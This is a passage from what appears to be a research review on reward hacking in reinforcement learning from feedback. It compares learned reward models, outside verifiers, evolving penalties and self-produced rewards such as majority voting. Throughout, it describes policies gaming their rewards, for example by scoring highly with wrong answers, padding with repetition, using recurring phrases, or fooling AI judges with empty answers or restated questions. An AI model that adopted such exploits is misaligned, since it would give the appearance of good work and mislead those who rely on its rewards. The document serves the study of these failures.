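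The researchers then repeated the training with all comparisons collected at the start. A program that knew the true reward replaced the human raters, so every label was correct, yet the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same moves. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the reward model probably learned a lot about losing and very little about scoring from the early clips.

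Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, though they collected comparisons faster at the start than later. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model before reinforcement learning began, because a policy can irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

### Reward models that fail to train a new policy

A policy can do well even when the reward model it trained with is badly wrong. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by training a reward model jointly with a policy, then freezing the reward model and using it to train a new policy from scratch. Simulated raters based their comparisons on the true reward.

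One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how much the original policy trained between batches of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. More training made the original policy better but the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy soon produces almost only good clips, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad running to good running, and a new policy needs that guidance.

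The problem was directly visible in a small environment with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons barely constrained the reward models' scores there, and some models scored places in the outer room higher than anywhere in the inner room. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. Averaging five reward models reduced these mistaken high scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

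The original policies had avoided these errors because of the order in which they learned. A developer who needs only the original policy can discard the reward model, but one who wants to use it to train a stronger policy, or to train the same policy for longer, can't rely on that order to avoid the errors.

### Repeated rounds of human feedback

Language model developers often update the reward model in rounds. They collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains mostly levelled off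 after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every design they tested.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. The three-answer example suggests why. Once the policy stops giving C, the worthless answer, new comparisons no longer include it, so a reward model trained only on those could overrate C again, and the policy would return to it. In the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, keeping every past sample also brought the policy close to the best response.

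Restarting each round from the reference policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. One reason is that the KL penalty then measures distance from a policy that has already gone wrong. Suppose the three-answer policy trained at β = 0.25, which gives C 91 percent of the time, becomes the new reference policy. Even with fully corrected scores, another round at the same β would leave C at 20 percent, whereas restarting from the original reference policy would reduce it to less than one in 10,000. Wolf and colleagues also mention the risk that a policy that has become nearly certain of its answers will hardly explore alternatives. This may have mattered more in their experiments, because they used a very weak penalty.

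### Cooper and its answer key

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model at every training step. They trained two small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared a fixed reward model, an updated one, and Math-Verify, a program that checks the final answer against an answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages over five tests.

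| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63 | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70 | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55 | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.05 | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The averages follow from the individual test scores. The published averages for the first two Qwen rows, 54.93 and 38.91, do not match those scores.)

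With a fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent around step 120. At the same time, the average reward jumped to nearly 1, which suggests that the policy had learned to get high rewards for wrong answers. When the reward model was updated during training, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

These updates relied on the answer key in two ways. The reward model read the reference answer alongside each response it scored. To update it, the researchers also took a response that Math-Verify had accepted, had an assistant model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, and used Math-Verify to confirm that the new answer was wrong. The reward model then learned to score the original above the rewrite. So an external reward signal was available throughout, and using it directly as the reward gave accuracy only about half a percentage point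 lower than using the updated reward model. The difference is probably because Math-Verify misses correct answers in unusual formats. In a separate test, 96 percent of the answers Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 percent of all correct answers.

It is also unclear why the updates worked. The wrong answers in the training pairs were rewrites by the assistant model, so the reward model never trained directly on the responses it had scored too highly. Its accuracy on a standard test was 89.4 percent before the updates and about 89.7 percent during them. A developer could therefore have learned almost nothing from that test about which reward model the policy could exploit.

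### A critic with an outside validator

Many tasks have no single answer to look up, but someone can still check individual claims or cases. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to decide what to check. The policy writes a response, the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, and an outside validator tests that point. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

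Let v(x, y, c) be 1 if response y to prompt x passes check c, and 0 if it fails. A response is fully correct only if it passes every check, so the ideal reward is

minimum over all checks c of v(x, y, c)

A good critic approximates this minimum with a single check. If two of the 20 facts in a biography are wrong, checking one at random would expose an error 10 percent of the time, while a perfect critic would expose one every time.

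For biographies, the validator compared facts with Wikipedia. After this training, the larger of two models got 88.9 percent of its facts right in eight-sentence biographies. Checking every fact during training led to 86.7 percent and required 5.7 times as many checks, while training on a fixed reward model led to 72.3 percent. For programming, the validator ran the critic's proposed test cases. This training raised the average score of a coding model's base version across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 percent, while training on a fixed reward model lowered it to 49.1 percent.

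The researchers also removed parts of the method in turn. The table shows the average number of facts per biography for the smaller model.

| Version | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Updated critic, random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic, real verdicts | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic, real verdicts | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

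Most of the improvement came from the validator. With random verdicts, the policy and critic still trained against each other, but the biographies became slightly less accurate. With real verdicts, even a fixed critic raised the share of correct facts to the highest level in the table, though partly because the policy wrote fewer facts. Updating the critic let the policy include more correct facts at nearly the same accuracy.

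In the programming task, the share of a fixed critic's test cases that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent as the policy learned to avoid them. An updated critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The final score on the HumanEval benchmark was 92.1 percent with the fixed critic and 93.3 percent with the updated one, a difference of only about two of the 164 problems.

### Searching for errors before the policy does

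Human labels are expensive, so some researchers look for a reward model's errors automatically and correct them without new labels. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to find responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. If s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, this adversarial policy earns

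s₁ − λs₂, as long as s₁ is above the average score of ordinary responses

Suppose the second model in the three-answer example scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of −1 instead of 3. With λ = 2, the adversarial policy would receive a reward of 5 for C and −1 for A, so it would learn to produce C. If both models gave C a score of 3, the policy would receive −3 for C and would not learn to produce it.

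Against a small reward model, this search produced an overrated response to every test prompt, while a policy that had simply overoptimized the same reward did so for about 8 percent of prompts. The search also succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models, which gave high scores to responses that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the original human comparisons, each marking an ordinary response as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search for adversarial responses no longer succeeded. A policy could train on the resulting reward model for three times as many steps as on a conventional one before hacking appeared.

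No person judged the added pairs. The method assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree strongly about it, and scores from a gold reward model supported this assumption. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 among adversarial responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. The method can still mislabel an excellent response that only one of the models scores highly.

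Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, label each response according to which of two policies wrote it. They train one policy on the human preferences and the other on the same preferences reversed. The reward model then guides the first policy towards good responses that the reward model underrates, and the second towards bad responses that it overrates. Retraining on these examples made the reward model less sensitive, on average, to changes such as padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, while its accuracy on unchanged responses stayed about the same. The original comparisons were again the only human information used.

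### Repairing a hand-written reward

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a human-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, and a rater compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. When the rater agrees with the original reward, the training loss discourages any correction. When the rater disagrees, the loss mainly favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour.

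In the three-answer example, a policy that maximizes the score gives C, but the rater prefers the reference policy's usual answer, B. The correction lowers C's score below B's. A then has the highest score, so a single comparison corrects the policy. The correction can also stop too early. If the policy settles on an answer that beats B but isn't the best, the reward already ranks the two answers as the rater does, so nothing more is corrected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, assuming noise-free preferences and comparisons between all the behaviour that the two policies can produce.

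The experiments tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with simulated raters who knew the true reward. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy on all four. After two updates, the method did much better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic.

The alternatives also used correct labels on recent behaviour, and some still failed. One learned the whole reward from comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did, and its performance rose and fell as it received more comparisons. In the tomato task, attempts that visited more tomatoes were always preferred, so after 1,800 comparisons the reward model gave points for every step onto a tomato square. The policy then stayed on one tomato square, although the true reward counts each tomato only once.

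Another method corrected the hand-written reward but compared only the policy's own attempts, all of which headed for the sprinkler. The rater preferred attempts that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the reward for that route increased and the policy never explored the rest of the grid. Comparing the policy's attempts with those of a different policy avoided this problem, and even a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one.

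The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, these policies came close to the best possible performance. Training for more steps than the repair had used did no harm in the traffic task and helped in the pandemic task, but in the insulin task the true reward eventually fell. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair. The repair apparently worked only for behaviour that a policy could reach in that many steps.

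### Retraining compared with evolving penalties

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied clinical counselling and creative writing, two tasks without answer keys. For counselling, the reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter language model, and training lasted 200 steps.

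With a fixed reward model, the policy picked up habits that spread to most of its responses. About 60 percent of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Another habit, naming the online forum the writing prompts came from, spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts that named the forum rose from 1 to 59 percent.

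Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one to a list. A smaller language model checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

s(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits found in the response)

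A habit is removed from the list once the policy stops showing it. The table gives scores on an outside benchmark for each task. The final score is the average over the last 50 steps.

| Reward | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Writing, peak | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Fixed reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

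The penalties raised the peak score as well as the final score, so the method did better than stopping ordinary training at its peak. Scores still declined slightly after the peak. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the main counselling results, so its grades could have been biased towards responses it had helped to shape. But the gap in final scores was similar when a different model graded the responses (4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without).

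Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counselling reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs built from earlier training responses to the original 30,000 or so examples. Each pair marked a high-scoring response with none of the listed habits as better than one with at least one of them. When they trained a new policy on the retrained model, the reward model's score again rose, while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The policy had mostly found new habits to exploit. Adding evolving penalties to the retrained model gave better results than using it alone.

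For the new pairs, a language model flagged responses that showed a listed habit, and the old reward model's scores determined which of the others were good enough to prefer. Psychologists made no new judgements, so the pairs could train the reward model to penalize the listed habits, but not to recognize good counselling better. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 percent.

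### Why the results differ

The studies differ in where the corrections came from and how often the reward changed.

| Study | Source of the corrections | When the reward changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | People, or the true reward | Throughout training | Good on most tasks, but poor with early comparisons only |
| Wolf and colleagues | Larger reward model | Before each of four rounds | Less overoptimization each round, some left |
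| Hong and colleagues | Answer key | Every step | No visible hacking |
| Wu and colleagues | Wikipedia or test cases | Every round | Steady improvement |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Disagreement between reward models | Twice, before policy training | Three times as many steps without hacking |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | True reward | Every round, then frozen | Good policies, but decline on one task with longer training |
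| Baldo and colleagues, retraining | Language model and old reward model | Once, before policy training | New kinds of hacking |
| Baldo and colleagues, penalties | Language models | Every five steps | Much smaller decline |

The type of task explains much of the contrast between Cooper and the retrained counselling model. In mathematics, a program could confirm each correction, and the reward model was given the correct answer. A counselling reply has no comparable program or correct answer. Cooper is the clearest success, but its task hardly needs a learned reward, since checking the answers directly worked almost as well.

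A reward model trained on labels from the true reward can still be wrong if the comparisons leave out the behaviour that would expose the error. This happened with the Pong agents and with the policy that stayed on one tomato square.

Update frequency may explain why retraining the counselling model failed. The retrained model, like the original, stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy had 200 steps in which to exploit the model's remaining errors, while the penalties kept changing in response to the policy. The insulin result fits this explanation, since the decline came only after the repairs had stopped. But the two counselling methods also applied corrections differently. A penalty lowers the reward directly whenever the judge finds the habit, whereas a retrained network has to generalize from examples, which can also change its scores for other responses. Retraining the reward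 model every few steps on new comparisons by psychologists would separate the effect of update frequency from these differences.

Evidence on the reward model's capacity is weaker. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulations of "alignment collapse", a larger reward model mostly prevented the collapse. Wolf and colleagues' smaller reward models had only 1 percent as many parameters as the gold model, so they may have been unable to represent some of its preferences however many rounds of labels they received. Capacity probably mattered less in Cooper, where a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model mainly had to compare a response with the reference answer. Judging a counselling reply is much harder, and a reward model that cannot represent what makes a reply good will keep making errors after each correction.

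## Experiments in which the model supplies its own reward

Baldo and colleagues used other language models to detect recurring bad behavior in the policy. In a stricter test, the policy's own outputs are the only source of reward during training. Researchers mostly run this test on mathematics problems, where they can compare the reward with an answer key withheld from the policy.

### Early gains

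The best-known success is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains a model on the test questions without the answer key, and rewards responses that match the model's own majority vote. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition exam. That is a gain of about eight correct answers.

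At the start of such training, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and makes up 10 percent of the samples, while the correct answer makes up 5 percent. Those 15 percent get the wrong reward, but the other 85 percent, which are scattered among other wrong answers, correctly get a reward of 0.

Training on the example question pushes the policy away from the correct answer, even though 92 percent of the rewards are right. Correct answers always earn 0 and some wrong answers earn 1, so J, the average reward for a correct answer minus that for a wrong one, is negative. As the rewarded wrong answer becomes more common, the rewards also become less accurate, until every sample has the same wrong answer and every reward is wrong.

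Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, also used no human-written questions. They supplied only a prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The same model wrote questions as the proposer and answered them as the solver, and the solver learned from the majority vote among its answers. The proposer earned a reward when the solver's answers neither all agreed nor all differed, which favours questions of moderate difficulty. For programming, the proposer also wrote five tests, and the solver's reward was the share of tests its program passed.

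The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by models with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Self-written problems, majority vote or own tests | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |
| Self-written problems, reward for answer format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |

The format reward accounted for about 20 percent of the gain in multiplication and about 70 percent in linear equations, so most of the improvement in linear equations did not depend on which answers won the vote.

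### Gains without correct rewards

He and colleagues tested whether early gains depend on correct majority answers. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong but shared by more than 40 percent of 64 samples, and trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, all 32 majority answers were still wrong, but accuracy on two competition exams rose.

The policy must therefore have learned something useful other than the answers, possibly the output format. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from such rewards to learning the correct format, and the later decline to suppressing the uncertain, transitional words that support reasoning.

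Random rewards are a more extreme case because they carry no information. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from them, not far below the 29.1 it gained from correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

*Spurious Rewards* (2026) attributes the gain to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, positive rewards stop raising a token that starts at a probability of 10 percent once it reaches 12 percent, but negative rewards still push it down. A token that starts at 90 percent never reaches its limit, which would be 108 percent. Random rewards can therefore hold back rare tokens while letting common ones grow, which sharpens the policy. According to the paper, sharpening strengthens this model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

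*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) attributes gains from incorrect rewards to the model's earlier exposure to the test problems. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their openings, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8 percent. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) objects that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. It reports that random rewards also improve models outside the Qwen family, and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model.

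The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so they do not settle the question. Two of the explanations could both be true, because the model could have memorized solutions and clipping could have allowed training on random rewards to bring them out. The dispute also weakens the evidence from test-time training, because the rise from 12.9 to 40.2 percent involved the same model, and Gupta and Joshi warn that its training data may have included AIME 2024 as well. They recommend that researchers compare any new reward with a random reward and a format reward, on tests published after the model.

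### Five rewards and how they fail

He et al. compared five rewards that the model produces itself, using longer training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the policy's most common answer | Gradual decline |
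| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

A policy rewarded by majority vote at first matched or beat one trained on the correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In one such run, Gupta and Joshi found that the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps.

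The probability reward and the entropy rewards fail differently because they treat length differently. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.105, or about 90 percent per token. The policy then adds 800 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 99.9 percent. The average log-probability rises to −0.022, so the trajectory-level reward improves although the solution is no better. The probability of the whole response falls by more than half, so the probability reward penalizes the repetition, along with any other text that the policy could omit.

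He et al. suggest correcting the bias towards short responses by averaging the log-probability over the response's length. But the trajectory-level reward is also an average log-probability, and it led to repetition, so the correction would probably replace the bias towards short responses with repetition.

Self-certainty and majority voting held up best, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which self-certainty remained stable for 150 steps, but two in which it collapsed in longer runs. In the first study, the policy exploited a frozen copy of the scorer after about 100 steps, so letting the reward change along with the policy seems to have delayed the failure.

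### Attempts to prevent the collapse

He et al. also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. The policy eventually got worse under nearly every setting. A KL penalty delayed the collapse under majority voting by only about 40 steps. When they combined all the settings that had made training more stable, the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

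Using more votes made training less stable. With 32 responses per problem, the policy collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for the whole pass. A larger vote identifies the policy's preferred answer more reliably, so it reinforces a wrong preference more consistently. In Ding's simulations, however, larger votes allowed more problems before collapse.

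The starting model mattered more than most settings. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept more than 80 percent of its rewards correct throughout. Greater size did not help, since Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a test of a starting model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from later training on correct answers, and the test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are correct, and measuring that requires an answer key. Without one, a developer can see that the votes have become unanimous but can't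 tell whether the answers are wrong.

Average accuracy can hide much of the damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, majority-vote training removed the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and added the ability to solve 0.7 percent, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. In the earlier example of ten problems, average accuracy also rose, although the policy could no longer solve four problems that it had sometimes solved before.

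### Training on one problem or thousands

To study individual problems, He and colleagues ran 25 training runs on one MATH-500 problem each, using the trajectory-level reward. In 22 runs, the model's most likely answer stayed correct or stayed wrong while the model's confidence grew. In two runs the answer changed from wrong to correct, and in one from correct to wrong. Whether a run moved toward a correct or a wrong answer depended mostly on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct, which was possible even when the model's most likely answer was wrong.

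Training on one problem also affected others. He and colleagues picked six problems whose highest-reward samples were mostly wrong, trained a model on each one alone, and tested the resulting models on two other problems. The answers to both changed from wrong to correct. But these were the same two problems the model had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so it already tended to be most confident in correct solutions to them. The result shows that sharpening can spread between problems, but provides little evidence of how often it helps.

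He et al. found that whether training collapsed depended on the number of problems. They trained for 600 steps with majority voting as the reward, on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable on the sets of 32 and 128 problems and collapsed on every set of 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem set never collapsed and the 512-problem set always did.

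Repeating each problem too often cannot explain the difference, because every problem in the smallest set came up 600 times, while those in the largest came up about once. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, whereas training on many shifts it more generally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting policy was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. Ding's account of a bias shared across problems also fits this pattern.

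Test-time training uses few enough problems to stay below this limit. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of another competition exam, accuracy rose on both that exam and AIME 2024 and stayed higher. Training on a small set with a self-produced reward therefore gives a limited gain, but adding more problems to keep improving brings the collapse back.

### Whether judging is easier than answering

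Voting and confidence are crude ways to judge an answer. A model could instead check whether each answer is right, which should work better if checking is easier than solving. For example, it can be extremely hard to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, but it is easy to check a proposed route.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used this task to separate the two abilities. They trained a small language model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid, using the implicit reward of direct preference optimization:

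s(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

On new networks, the model picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time but never produced one. Razin and colleagues explain how this is possible by proving that a model can score every correct response at least δ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β). For example, if that factor is 2.7 and correct responses start with a total probability of one in a million, their final probability is at most 2.7 in a million.

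The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to judge what it cannot do. But the model learned from correctly labelled pairs, so it had outside information about what a valid route looks like. A good judge is also not enough to train a good policy, because reinforcement learning cannot reward valid routes if the policy never produces any.

A language model without such training may judge poorly, and its judgement can get worse as the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges without a reference answer caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. The judges also rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest. If the same pattern holds during training, the reward becomes less reliable as the policy gets better.

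### Self-verification on arithmetic puzzles

He and colleagues tested self-judgement on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained the model on 4,000 puzzles and prompted it to check each of its own solutions and answer true or false.

He and colleagues do not make it entirely clear what computed the reward. In one sentence they write that the ground-truth scoring function did, which would make this ordinary training with a checking program. Other details suggest that the reward came from the model's own verdicts. They call the self-verification score the "proxy reward used during training", and they report that the reward's agreement with the truth dropped around step 200, which could not happen if the ground-truth score were the reward. Whether one model learned at all also depended on the wording of the checking prompt, which would not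 have affected a program. The scoring function was probably used to measure the results and to supply the reward in a separate comparison run.

On that reading, self-verification worked. Accuracy rose well above the level reached by training on the trajectory-level reward. The policy seems to have begun exploiting its own judgement around step 200, but the agreement then recovered to above 50 percent and the true score kept rising. The rising true score is better evidence than that level of agreement, which does not in itself show good judgement because a judge that approves every answer is right whenever the policy is.

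The task was unusually favourable because the prompt listed the puzzle's rules and the model only had to apply them, which a short program could have done without error. The untrained base model succeeded with only one of two prompts. That prompt also included an instruction to reject empty answers and answers made of words, both of which policies have used to fool AI judges. An instruction-trained version of the model learned with either prompt, improving from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. People therefore still supplied useful information by providing the rules and, for the weaker model, by anticipating how it might cheat.

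### Learning from one's own judgements

For general requests, there are no such rules to list. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on its own judgements. The model wrote several responses to each request, graded them, and was then trained with direct preference optimization to prefer the best response to the worst. The updated model wrote and graded the responses for the next round. Over three rounds, the model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from about 10 to 20 percent.

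The improvement depended partly on human data, since the first model had trained on human-written responses and human ratings. Another AI model decided the win rate, and the responses grew much longer, which AI judges tend to favour. Three rounds are too few to show whether the process would continue to improve the model or eventually lead it to exploit its own preferences.

Training can still go wrong when the judge is a separate, fixed model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies learned to exploit judges of every size tested when the judges answered without reasoning first. In another study, where the judges could see a reference answer, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate left the policy worse than its starting model, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

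Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task much further from arithmetic. A language model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

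The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near the 50 percent expected from guessing. The standard error on so few pairs is about 5 points, so the best result is only about two standard errors above chance.

TASTE did not train a policy on these judgements, but the scores suggest that the reward would be weak. If a judge's errors were random, 60 percent accuracy would give the better proposal a reward 60 percent of the time and the worse one 40 percent, for a J of 0.2. An expert's 77 percent accuracy would give a J of 0.54. Random errors would mostly slow learning, but Baig and colleagues found signs of a systematic error. When both proposals address the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how directly each answers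 it. A policy could learn to exploit this error by restating the question and promising to answer it.

The human labels are also uncertain, since researchers agreed with each other only about 53 percent of the time before discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. For now, most evidence that models can judge their own work comes from tasks that can be checked by following a known procedure.

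### Correcting the vote with a few outside checks

Several methods try to stabilize majority voting without outside information, for example by also requiring agreement across rephrased versions of a question. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such methods delay collapse but cannot correct errors that the policy makes consistently. Small amounts of outside information can correct these errors.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtained correct labels for 20 percent of the problems and used the policy's own answers for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented collapse when the method selected which problems to label, but not when it chose them at random. The ten-problem example, in which majority voting ends with six answers right and four wrong, suggests why. Two labels placed at random would correct 0.8 wrong answers on average and raise the final accuracy from 60 to 68 percent,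 while two labels placed on problems the policy gets wrong would raise it to 80 percent. Those problems are hard to find without the answers, because a divided vote can show where the policy is unsure but not where it is confidently wrong.

An outside check can help even when most of the answers it approves are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a tool to check answers before the vote. Only 25 to 39 percent of the answers it approved were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that giving approved answers extra weight still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding the unapproved answers made results worse.

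The tool's approvals are still informative at low precision when correct answers are rare. Suppose 10 percent of a policy's answers are correct, 20 percent agree on one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. The tool approves 60 percent of correct answers and 15.6 percent of wrong ones, so 30 percent of the answers it approves are correct. If each approved answer counts as five votes, then out of 100 answers the correct one receives 34 votes and the leading wrong one about 32. But with only eight samples, the tool would approve none about 17 percent of the time, and often just one or two. That may be why discarding the unapproved answers did harm.

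*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the most thorough check. For each problem, it selects the most common answer among the policy's samples. An automatic system then translates the problem and that answer into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and tries to prove the answer correct. If the proof succeeds, responses with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

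If the majority answer is not proved, it may be wrong, or the system may have failed to translate or prove a correct answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues did not want to reward an unproven majority answer, but the policy would learn nothing from the problem if every response received a reward of 0. They therefore penalize the majority answer and favour the more popular of the remaining answers. The table applies their formula to ten samples, with the penalty strength set to 1 for illustration.

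| Answer | Samples | Reward if the majority answer is proved | Reward if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority) | 5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.175 |

The fallback rewards are small, but GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation. When the proof fails, this gives B a score of about 1.2, which is higher than the 1 that A would get if the proof succeeded. An unverified answer can therefore be reinforced more strongly than a proven one. If A was correct and the proof system failed to confirm it, the update moves the policy away from the right answer.

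Despite this risk, Gupta and Joshi report that the method worked about as well as training with correct answers for all three models tested. In one case, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56. Chen, Fu and colleagues also found that their models gave more varied answers and solved more problems when allowed several attempts, which would make sense if the fallback preserves minority answers.

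The check covers only one answer per problem instead of every response, but it still gives the policy an external reward signal throughout training. It works only for problems that the system can state formally. An accepted answer can also be wrong despite its proof. Gupta and Joshi report that 84.5 percent of accepted answers were correct. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so if the translation has changed the problem, a wrong answer can earn the full reward.

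## What AI companies report from their own training

Companies train their largest models on several kinds of reward at once, including answer keys, program tests, learned reward models and the policy's own judgements. Their reports describe which outside checks they keep, and sometimes what went wrong in a released model. They rarely compare two full training runs that differ only in the reward, so readers can seldom tell how a different reward would have changed the result.

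### A proof writer and its verifier

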